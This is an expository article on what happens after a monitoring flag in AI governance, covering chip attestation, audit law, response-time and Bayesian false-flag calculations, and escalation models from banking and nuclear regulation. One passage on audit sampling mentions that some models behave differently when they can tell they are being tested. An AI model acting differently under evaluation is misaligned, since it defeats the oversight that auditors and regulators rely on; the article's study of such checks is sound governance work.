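# Enforcement and escalation in AI monitoring and attestation: what happens after a flag is raised

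## What must be settled before a flag is raised

Enforcement and escalation in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) are the steps that follow a flag, which is an unchecked signal from a monitoring system that something may be wrong. AI companies monitor how customers use their models, and some governments have begun to require reports and audits from the companies. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which states would inspect one another's data centres. Any of these can produce a flag, and the cause may be a faulty cable rather than a broken rule.

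What happens after a flag is raised depends on people and the powers they hold. Enforcement means measures that compel correction, stop an activity or penalise a violation. Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority, or moving to a stronger measure, when the previous step has not settled it. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have had rules for this stage for decades. For AI, much of this is still undecided, and it is best settled before the first flag is raised, because afterwards each party knows which answer would hurt it.

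### Monitoring and attestation

Monitoring is ongoing observation of an AI system, its users, its developer or its hardware to detect departures from a rule or a declaration. It often consists of collecting attestations at intervals. An attestation is a statement that something is as claimed. How far it can be trusted depends on who or what backs it, which may be a cryptographic signature, an independent auditor or a responsible officer.

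*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to sign reports and authenticate itself to a remote computer. One method the paper describes would check where exported chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip an empty message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. The signature shows only that whoever holds the key replied, so an attacker who extracts the key can make another machine pass for the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as the main security problem of the approach. A chip without power, such as one in a shipping crate, can't reply.

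An auditor can assess matters that no chip can attest to, such as a company's internal controls. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, above a threshold that each law sets) to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the lead auditor signs the report, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation, and the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency within 30 days of receiving it. This deadline does not apply to correcting deviations.

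In an officer's attestation, a named person inside the company signs a statement of facts and is accountable if it is false. US export controls on AI chips include a similar requirement. Some data centres have standing approval, as "validated end users", to receive controlled chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that these data centres must in return keep inventory logs and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls. These reports would become officers' attestations if a rule named the person who must sign them.

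Certification is narrower than attestation. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification as attestation by a third party, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) reserves "third party" for a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A consultant the company hires and controls still counts as the company. So neither a chip's signed report nor an officer's statement is a certificate. Some audit opinions would probably count as certificates under the standard's wording. In ordinary use, though, a certificate is a standing status under a published standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as one example. Customers rely on that status until it lapses or the certifier withdraws it, whereas an audit opinion covers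 a period that has ended.

Neither form obliges anyone to act on a bad result. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the ISO definition of attestation, which includes a note that the statement does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Any obligation to act has to come from a separate law, contract or treaty.

### From flag to closure

A case passes through six steps: flag, check, finding, decision, action and closure. Unless the rules settle the relevant point in advance, someone can stall at any step, usually without breaking a rule.

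A flag needs a trigger, a written description of the observation that starts the process. It also needs a baseline, the declaration or rule that an observation must depart from to count as a discrepancy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) explains that without clear rules in a treaty, verifiers cannot tell what counts as non-compliance. Someone must also have a duty to look. Under US export rules, a "red flag" in a transaction obliges the exporter to inquire, and exporters may not protect themselves by avoiding the information.

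The rule must name who does the check, what access they have and when they must finish. When the time limit starts matters as much as how long it is. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. On that wording, a developer that spends a week checking before it reaches such a belief still has the full 72 hours to report.

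The method of the check needs equal care. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during inspections. An inspector who was allowed to read the stickers but not to switch on a machine would have closed the case without detecting the replicas.

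To make a finding is to conclude that a discrepancy is real and judge how serious it is. The rule must settle who has the authority to do this and how much evidence they need. The operator of a data centre knows the equipment best but also has the strongest interest in a harmless explanation. This is a reason to let the operator supply evidence and have someone else make the finding.

Computer security already separates making a finding from deciding what to do about it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a device that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" that applies its own policy to the result to grant or refuse access. The verifier can conclude that a machine is in a bad state and still have no say over whether the machine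 stays connected. So the rule must name the deciding authority and list the actions open to it. A regulator that can only revoke a licence may well do nothing about a moderate violation.

The action needs its own deadline and someone able to carry it out. The case also needs a test for closure, or it will lapse when people turn to other work. One method in Avellar and Grunewald has most of these parts. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and order the owner to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. A chip's arrival on time is evidence that it was not abroad, because the short deadline makes it hard to bring one back in time. A late or missing chip triggers an investigation or an on-site inspection. If a chip arrives and matches the records, it goes back to its owner and the case is closed.

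A response of this kind is binding, meaning that its trigger, deadline, responsible authority, action and test for closing are all fixed in advance. The simplest working example may be the hardware watchdog that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a timer in a protected part of a computer that forces a reboot into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the system's health. Malware that has taken over the machine cannot prevent the reboot. Few matters in AI governance are simple enough to leave to a timer, but the example shows that a missing answer can also be a trigger, so every deadline needs a default action for when nobody replies.

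### A data centre with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company has declared to a regulator that its data centre holds 10,000 AI chips. Each chip must return a signed daily report confirming its identity and location. One day, some of the chips do not return a valid report.

The chips may have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year after hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a site of this size would replace about 45 chips a year, so an occasional unresponsive chip means little. Statistical analysis is needed to decide how many in one day should cause concern. Someone may also have sold the chips or be using them for a training run that the company did not declare.

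Suppose first that the regulator has set out a binding response. The deadlines below are as invented as the data centre.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What completes the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Monitoring software | None | The list of unresponsive chips reaches the operator and a duty officer at the regulator |
| Check | Operator | 24 hours | The operator restores each chip or explains the failure by serial number |
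| Finding | Inspector | 48 hours | The inspector sees the remaining chips powered on, or records them as unexplained |
| Decision | Named official at the regulator | 24 hours | The official chooses a measure from a published list |
| Action | Operator, under order | 12 hours | The operator cuts power to the racks in question |
| Closure | Inspector | Open | Every declared chip attests again, or the inspector has accounted for it |

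If the operator misses the first deadline, the case goes to the inspector anyway. If the inspector cannot get in, the chips count as unexplained. Cutting power works only on chips still in the building. For chips that have left, the official needs measures against the company, such as stopping further deliveries.

Without the table, the same monitoring software logs the same failures and sends a message to the operator's maintenance desk. An engineer restarts some of the chips and records the others as faults, which they may be. No rule requires her to inform the regulator, and she has no authority to switch off a paying customer's job on a suspicion. The regulator sees the numbers in the next half-yearly report and writes to ask for an explanation, but sets no deadline. By then the chips could have been gone for six months, even though nobody has lied or missed a deadline.

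### Response time

Response time runs from the first flag to the action that stops or corrects the problem. It is the sum of the delays in between:

R = t(check) + t(finding) + t(decision) + t(action)

In the table this comes to 24 + 48 + 24 + 12 = 108 hours, or four and a half days. Closure comes later and does not count. The violation also has a head start, the detection delay D between its beginning and the flag, which is at most a day if the chips report daily. If H is the time that the violation needs to do its harm, the response prevents the harm only when

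D + R < H.

H varies widely with the rule and the scale of the violation. Several treaty proposals would cap the computation used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the outright prohibitions in four such proposals, which start at 10^24 FLOP in the strictest and 10^27 in the two loosest. The following example treats crossing the cap as the harm. If 500 of the unresponsive chips are running an undeclared training job, each at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (roughly the pace of an Nvidia H100), together they perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day and need 58 days to reach the strictest cap. The binding response stops them within five and a half days, before they have done a tenth of that computation. A regulator who waits for the half-yearly report can end up acting four months after the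 cap is crossed.

With all 10,000 chips on the job, the developer would reach the cap in less than three days, so the same binding response would be too slow. Under a cap of 10^27, the same chips would need almost eight years, and even a slow regulator could act in time. A rule-maker can shorten the steps for larger flags, or allow a temporary power cut while the check is still running. The power cut will sometimes halt an honest customer's work because of a bad cable, so someone has to decide beforehand how often that is acceptable.

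The inequality also calls into question a common standard for detection. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want "early" warning signs, meaning signs that appear before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Detection on the last day before that point would meet the standard but leave no time to respond.

### What verification research leaves out

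Most research on verifying AI agreements covers only detection. Scher and Thiergart review dozens of mechanisms but leave enforcement out of scope, although they concede that tamper-evident chips do not prevent tampering and need enforcement alongside them. Wasil and colleagues, who examine ten methods, call the reaction to a violation "a separate important question". They add that it should be proportionate, so that small-scale chip smuggling draws a weaker response than an unauthorised training run.

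Later work has only partly narrowed the gap. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list what states might do about a serious violation, from sanctions and reciprocal non-compliance to cyber or physical attack. The list does not set a trigger, a deadline or a deciding authority. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose subtitle includes "enforcement", survey measures such as kill switches and powering off hardware that inspectors cannot verify. But they end their analysis at detection, and leave to other researchers what triggers a response, who runs the regime and how states settle disputes. Al Ramiah and colleagues are a partial exception because they plan rules, enforcement and verification as one sequence, in which licensing blocks unauthorised training before it starts and regulators seize chips or fine data centres after a violation.

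Detection and enforcement cannot be cleanly separated, because an engineer who does not know R cannot tell how fast detection has to be. The omission can still be defended as a division of labour, since punishment depends on detection and the people who know how to secure a chip rarely know how sanctions work.

The older objection is about deterrence. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation study, argues that the risk of detection may fail to deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. A year later, Iklé asked "After detection—what?" and complained that the arms control debate focused on how to detect violations. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his distinction between measures that only restore the earlier balance and measures that punish. Iklé summed up the bet that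 restoration alone offers a violator as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from a violation that stays hidden, and C the net loss to the violator after a response. A violator gains on average when (1 − p)G > pC. If the response only restores the earlier position, C is zero and the violator gains on average at any p below 1. If C equals G, p must reach one half to remove that average gain. If C is nine times G, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough. Governments do not know these numbers, and some will take the risk even when the odds are against them, but a research programme that works only on detection addresses just one of the three terms.

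Arms control built procedures for the stage after detection. In 2001, Roberts listed standing consultative commissions, review conferences and an international body to investigate alleged breaches of the chemical weapons ban. He also judged that the unresolved cases of the time, including Iraq and North Korea, threatened the whole regime.

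## How a flag becomes a finding

A check that catches most violations can still raise mostly false flags. Honest sites usually far outnumber violators, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The share of flags that are false largely determines how much work it takes to turn a flag into a finding.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 sites and one in 1,000 is in violation. Its check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 violators and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest sites. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are right, so a flagged site has a 4.3% chance of being in violation.

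Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(violation | flag) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

The rule is easier to apply to odds. Before the check, the odds of a violation are 1 to 999. A flag is 45 times as likely at a violating site as at an honest one (0.90 / 0.02), so it raises the odds to 45 to 999. A second flag, from an independent check of the same quality, multiplies the odds by 45 again. That makes 2,025 to 999, or a 67% chance of a violation. A third such flag would raise the chance to 99%.

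The second check also misses one violation in ten, so a regulator that drops every unconfirmed case drops nine of the 90 violators the first check caught. Still, fewer than one in 200 of the dropped sites is a violator.

The jump to 67% assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that an honest site that trips the first is no more likely than any other honest site to trip the second. This is untrue if both checks rely on the same faulty sensor or the same outdated inventory. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also trip the second check, the regulator is left with 81 violators and 999 honest sites, and the chance that a site with two flags is a violator is 7.5% instead of 67%. If more than about 4% of the wrongly flagged sites trip the second check, a site with two flags is more likely to be honest than not.

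Repeating a check has the same weakness. One proposed method has the verifier re-run part of a declared AI computation and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists innocent reasons for a mismatch. Random memory errors are very rare, at most one or thirty per billion device-hours of computation, depending on the study. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would produce one about every 139 days, and the mismatch would disappear on a second run. But if the operator and the verifier round numbers differently, the mismatch can recur on every run, so they have to agree beforehand on rounding, random seeds and how inputs are grouped.

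### When 60 failures are ordinary and 120 are not

In the data centre with 10,000 chips, suppose each honest chip has a 0.5% chance of missing its report on a given day, usually because of a restart or a network fault. If the failures are independent, the expected number is

10,000 × 0.005 = 50,

with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7. A day with 60 failures is ordinary, since an honest site would have at least that many about one day in eleven. A count of 120 is ten standard deviations above the average, and independent failures would practically never produce it.

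The regulator might flag anything above 71, which is three standard deviations over the average. An honest site would exceed that threshold about one day in 500. With 1,000 such sites, the regulator would still get around two false flags a day.

A strict threshold also makes small thefts easy to hide. If a company sells ten chips, the expected count rises to 60, and nobody looking at daily totals would notice. Serial numbers help because a chip that has only restarted will report again, while a sold chip will not. If about 45 chips are replaced a year and each replacement takes two weeks, about two dead chips would be missing at any time. Twelve chips silent for a week would stand out, and an inspector could check them all by hand.

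The calculation fails when a single fault silences many chips at once. Suppose that on one day in 100 a bad software update silences an extra 100 chips. The average daily count rises only from 50 to 51, but the count now passes 120 three or four times a year. So a count of 120 shows that something affected many chips together, which could be a violation or the update. An engineer can sort the silent chips by software version, rack and time of last report, then restore the old version on a few of them. If these report again, the update is probably the cause. Someone could still have removed chips on the same day, so any that stay silent after the repair need a separate explanation.

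### The steps in between

The first step is to preserve the evidence, before anyone asks a question that could prompt its deletion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators might keep sensitive training and usage data for perhaps only days, especially when no discrepancy has turned up. Under such a rule, a flag has to stop the deletion automatically. Storage is no great obstacle, since the paper estimates that storing the data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it, or less. For missing chips, the evidence would include past signed reports, power readings and delivery records.

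An appendix to the paper lists how a verifier could respond to inconclusive evidence, from the least to the most severe response. The first is to ask the operator for clarification. The paper cites arms control, where permanent consultative commissions have helped to settle similar ambiguities. The operator's answer should resolve most false flags in the data centre.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the verifier can check more chips or workloads, or interview more staff. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount a facility's whole inventory. A clean result is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If 500 of the 10,000 chips are non-working replicas, an inspector who switches on 60 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one replica (1 − 0.95^60). If only 50 are replicas, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to test about 600 chips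 to bring it back to 95%.

Sampling an AI system's behaviour is also difficult because some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes drawing the sample from the system's real use. The auditor picks the cases at random and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection in advance, which hides the choice from the company and prevents the auditor from changing it later. Someone independent must then judge the sampled cases. deVadoss has tried the method only in simulations.

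More intrusive inspection comes next. A compliance test that normally returns only "yes" or "no" could return more detail, and more people could look at what the operator declared, starting with the operator's own employees. The most intrusive step is for the verifier to read the code itself. This gives up the confidentiality that made the operator willing to accept monitoring, so there is good reason to leave it until late.

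In extreme cases the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. A pause rules out a continuing violation on those clusters but not on hidden ones, and it can be very expensive. Since it comes before any finding, it should expire on a fixed date unless an official renews it, so that an unresolved doubt doesn't become a permanent ban.

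The appendix also suggests partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that nobody can split one large violation into many ambiguous ones. These penalties are harder to defend, because if enforcers applied them after a single flag in the example above, 96% of those penalized would be honest. They make more sense against an operator with a long run of unexplained discrepancies.

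### Who has to explain

The operator has the records, so it can usually explain an innocent discrepancy more easily than a regulator can prove a violation. This favours requiring the operator to explain discrepancies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a regime could go further and presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a procedural violation.

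Suppose 90% of violators would refuse to answer, and so would 10% of honest operators, perhaps to protect a customer's secrets. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a violation by nine, and after a single flag the probability rises from 4.3% to 29%. A presumption treats that 29% as if it were proof. The best argument for a presumption is that honest operators will rarely refuse if refusing means losing the case. But some honest operators will be unable to explain a discrepancy, for instance because a contractor lost the maintenance log. The procedural route handles such cases better. The inspector records that 12 chips are unaccounted for, which is true whatever the reason, and the operator faces a penalty for that without anyone having to decide that it smuggled them.

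US banking law instead puts the burden of looking for an innocent explanation on the bank. Banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report (SAR) on certain transactions of $5,000 or more. Under the federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), these include transactions that are unusual for the customer and for which the bank knows of "no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. Nobody may tell the customer about the report. A chip regulator could keep a flag secret for a day or two while it secures evidence, but it cannot investigate much further without asking the operator where the chips are.

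### How much proof an action needs

No single level of proof suits every response. Let p be the probability of a violation, L the harm that a measure would prevent at a violating site, and C its cost at an honest one. The measure is worth taking when pL > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L).

The table sets L at 100 for every measure and uses invented costs.

| Measure | Cost at an honest site (C) | Probability needed |
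|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 1% |
| Inspect the chips | 10 | 9% |
| Cut power to the racks for a week | 100 | 50% |
| Revoke the operator's licence | 900 | 90% |

On these figures, a single flag (4.3%) justifies only asking a question. A refusal to answer (29%) justifies an inspection, and two independent flags (67%) justify cutting the power. Revocation would require a third independent flag. The formula leaves out the value of the information gained from early steps, so the real threshold for asking questions is even lower.

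The weak point is L, which nobody can measure for a catastrophe that has not happened. If an official sets it at 10,000, a probability of only 1% justifies the power cut, and any single flag is enough. Depending on how seriously people take AI risk, they could use this method to justify almost any measure or none at all. That is a reason to set the thresholds when writing the rule and to prefer reversible measures.

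The cost of a fallback is easy to overlook. deVadoss considers an AI system that has deteriorated and a fallback, such as human staff, that could take over its work. If the system fails on 5% of tasks and the staff on 1%, withdrawing the system prevents four failures per 100 tasks. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the extra cost of the staff is lower than the cost of those four failures. A regulator that looks only at incident counts will favour withdrawal however much the staff cost. deVadoss admits that the result is elementary, but regulators can easily make this mistake when incident reports leave out the cost of the fallback.

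Repeated tests can lower the standard of proof unintentionally. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing a test and its developer can retry with a fresh test each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The same problem arises when an operator keeps requesting new inspections until one clears it. Halving the permitted error at each attempt can keep the overall risk under 5%, but eventually makes it very hard for a good system to pass. deVadoss also discusses a looser scheme in which each successful certification restores some of the permitted error. This limits the proportion of certificates that are wrong, but not the chance that at least one is.

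A finding also has to say how serious the violation is, for which auditors have severity grades and the US reactor regulator has colours.

### What banks' reports show about volume

A bank needs only "reason to suspect" a crime to file a SAR. This low standard fits the formula, since a report harms an innocent customer much less than a frozen account would. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The time limit starts when the bank first detects facts that may be grounds for a report, which is earlier than the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72 hours in Illinois. The bank then keeps its supporting documents for five years, but the rule sets no deadline for anyone to read the report.

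Banks and other financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Incentives explain at least part of this volume. The law protects a bank from liability to the customer when it files, and the bank can be penalised if it fails to file. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025 for breaches of the wider law behind these reports. For the bank, then, C is small and L is large, which gives it an incentive to report even on weak suspicion. FinCEN (2026) has proposed a change that might weaken this incentive. Under the proposal, once a bank has properly set up its monitoring programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme.

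It is much harder to say how many of the reports anyone uses. Of the investigations that the US tax agency's criminal branch opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report under the banking law, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started about a tenth of its cases. But 88.6% of the cases had at least one bank report of some kind linked to the main subject. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to such reports, though the reports did not necessarily lead to the arrests. None of these figures measures what share of the 4.8 million SARs made any difference.

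The best count of unused reports covers currency transaction reports, which financial firms file automatically for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure for SARs is probably higher, because most cash reports describe lawful business. Access is also a poor measure of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read a summary on screen without leaving a record.

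The cash threshold has not changed since 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports in each year since 2014 by at least 90%. A threshold for AI computation written into law could likewise cover more activity over time as computing gets cheaper.

Unused reports may still have value. Investigators mostly treat them as an archive to search when they already have a name, and officials told GAO that the cash reports push criminals into conduct that is easier to spot, such as splitting up deposits. But few agencies record what came of a report. According to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*, FinCEN gets little data on this from law enforcement, and banks have long asked for more feedback. Without that feedback, a bank cannot tell how many of its flags were false or whether a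 new threshold would be better. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it did not record what came of each flag.

An archive also helps little while a violation is under way. An undeclared training run on all 10,000 chips would cross the strictest cap weeks before a 30-day report was due. FinCEN has a separate procedure for urgent cases, the Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad. In 2025 it received 392 referrals covering $362.6 million, and its partners froze half of that sum. That is few enough cases for someone to act on each, though the comparison with SARs is not quite fair, since a victim who reports a theft already knows that something is wrong.

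## How responses are tied to the seriousness of a finding

Once an inspector has confirmed a discrepancy and determined how serious it is, someone has to choose a response. The law can leave that choice to an official who knows the case, or it can fix a response in advance for each level of seriousness. Regulators have tried both, and neither has worked as well as its designers hoped.

### Persuasion first, with a severe last step

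The best-known theory of how officials should choose a response is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. It arranges responses in an enforcement pyramid. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) describes it, a regulator first explains the purpose of a rule to win compliance. If that fails, it moves to warning letters or civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

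For a data centre with missing chips, the steps might be, in order, a question about serial numbers, a written warning, a fine, an order to cut power and a ban on buying more chips. Starting gently makes sense when most flags are false, because it keeps honest operators cooperating. But the gentle steps depend on the severe ones, since a company can ignore a warning letter if it believes the regulator has nothing stronger or would never use it.

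One objection to the pyramid is that some violations do all their harm the first time. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, which calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement, describes it as always beginning at the bottom. A developer with 10,000 chips could exceed the strictest proposed cap on training before answering the regulator's first letter. Defenders can reply that the theory was never so rigid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) presents it as an attitude rather than a defined programme, with regulators fitting their reactions to the situation. An official could then start near the top when the stakes are high, but the theory would give much less guidance, because the official would need some other rule for deciding where to start.

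The pyramid is also hard to put into practice. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved challenging, and suggests that practitioners like the model partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what such theories offer a regulator that struggles with detection or cannot easily redeploy its staff. Tit for tat also needs repeated dealings, which a regulator would have with the few frontier developers but perhaps not with a chip smuggler who sets up a new company for each shipment.

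Some companies are so powerful that a regulator's threat to take the last step is not credible. *Responsive regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, proposes "networked escalation" for such cases, in which a regulator that cannot escalate alone brings in others who can add pressure. For AI, these might be insurers, cloud customers or other governments. The page also lists studies that he considers evidence that responsive regulation works, but he co-authored the theory, so the list is not an independent review. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) argues that violence as the last step can be counterproductive, so a harsher last step does not always make persuasion work better. This matters for AI treaty proposals that make physical attack the last step.

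Before 1991, the three US federal bank regulators had strong powers and wide discretion, but they preferred to work informally with banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of the cases, the process neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. GAO judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72, where known problems had gone uncorrected or the bank had a history of violating rules or orders. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, although regulators did not choose those banks at random. GAO recommended a "tripwire" system, in which regulators would have to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

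### Banks: a ratio sets the response

Congress passed such a system in December 1991, under the name prompt corrective action. It mainly watches capital, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors or other creditors lose money. Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets, in some measures after weighting the assets by risk. OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule of the regulator for national banks, sets these thresholds as of June 2026:

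| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Common equity / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / average assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
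| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Tier 1 capital is the higher-quality part of total capital, and common equity is the strictest measure of it. A bank must pass every test in a category's row to belong to either of the top two categories, and failing a single test is enough to put it in a lower category. A bank whose tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less is "critically undercapitalised", a fifth category below these four. The largest banks face an additional leverage test, and some small banks may use a simpler one.

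The process starts automatically because the law treats a bank as notified of its category on the date its quarterly financial report is due. A regulator therefore cannot delay the process by failing to send a letter. If something happens between reports that would lower the bank's category, the bank has 15 days to tell the OCC.

An undercapitalised bank immediately faces limits on dividends, management fees, growth and expansion. It has 45 days to file a plan for restoring its capital, and the OCC normally has 60 days to respond. Until the OCC accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. If the bank files no plan, or fails to carry it out in a material respect, the law treats it as significantly undercapitalised, regardless of its capital ratios.

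The U.S. Code requires the regulator of a significantly undercapitalised bank to take at least one action from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell shares, making it shrink and dismissing its directors. The regulator must take some of these actions, such as requiring a share sale or a merger, unless it determines that they would not serve the law's purpose. The bank also needs written approval to pay bonuses to senior executives or raise their pay.

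Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, the regulator must appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it down, or a conservator, who runs it. The regulator may do something else only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. This exemption expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The bank can avoid this only if it has positive net worth, is following its plan and meets tests on earnings and bad loans, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that they do not expect it to fail.

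The law therefore leaves room for judgement, but it makes closure the default and requires officials to give reasons, repeatedly, for keeping a weak bank open. Regulators can also act earlier under their other powers. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can treat a bank in unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to move it into the critical category.

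### Reactors: colours and columns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades each finding by its significance, because reactor safety has no single measure like a bank's capital ratio. Inspectors first decide whether an issue is more than minor. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC recently added numerical thresholds and standard questions to make that decision more consistent. The NRC then rates findings that are more than minor as Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). It also assigns colours to performance indicators, which operators report every quarter.

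The combination of colours places the plant in a column of the "action matrix". NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), in the edition of 14 May, sets out these responses:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections | Nobody specially |
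| 2 | Any other White results | Extra inspection, which reviews the operator's analysis of the causes | A branch chief or division director |
| 3 | One Yellow | Wider inspection, with an independent check of how far the problem extends | The regional administrator |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | The widest inspection and a letter recording the operator's commitments; orders up to a shutdown are possible | The agency's executive director, and the commissioners, normally within six months |
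| 5 | Performance that the NRC judges unacceptable | Shutdown order | The executive director and the commissioners |

A more serious column therefore brings in more senior people as well as more inspection. Escalation is automatic up to Column 4, but entry into Column 5 depends on whether the NRC still has reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public, rather than on a count of colours.

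Under the May edition, a White finding that the operator identified itself also no longer moves a plant out of Column 1, which gives operators a reason to look for and report problems. However, the current criteria put a plant in Column 3 only for a Yellow result, so even many White findings leave it in Column 2. The NRC can still address a pattern of lesser findings, because it separately tracks recurring weaknesses in areas such as human performance.

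The matrix is strict about closing findings. If an indicator returns from White to Green before the extra inspection, the NRC opens a substitute White finding that stays until the operator passes the inspection. An appeal does not suspend a finding's effect. A plant in Column 4 remains there until inspectors have verified the commitments in the letter, and according to the manual, real improvement typically takes more than several quarters. An AI regulator could apply the same principle to chips that stop reporting. The operator would still have to explain where the chips had been, even after they started reporting again and the flag disappeared.

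Officials can depart from the NRC's matrix when the response it prescribes is too strict or too lenient. The regional office must justify the deviation in a memorandum, the executive director must approve it and inform the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the memorandum. The NRC must also consider whether the rule needs changing. This seems a good model for AI rules, because nobody writing them today can foresee every case, and publishing the memorandum makes it difficult to be lenient quietly.

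The colours measure safety significance, which is a poor guide to intent, so the NRC handles wilful violations and those that obstruct regulation under a separate enforcement policy. An AI regime would need a similar second scale. Twelve missing chips provide little computing power, but if an operator faked the reports on them, every other report from the site would be in doubt.

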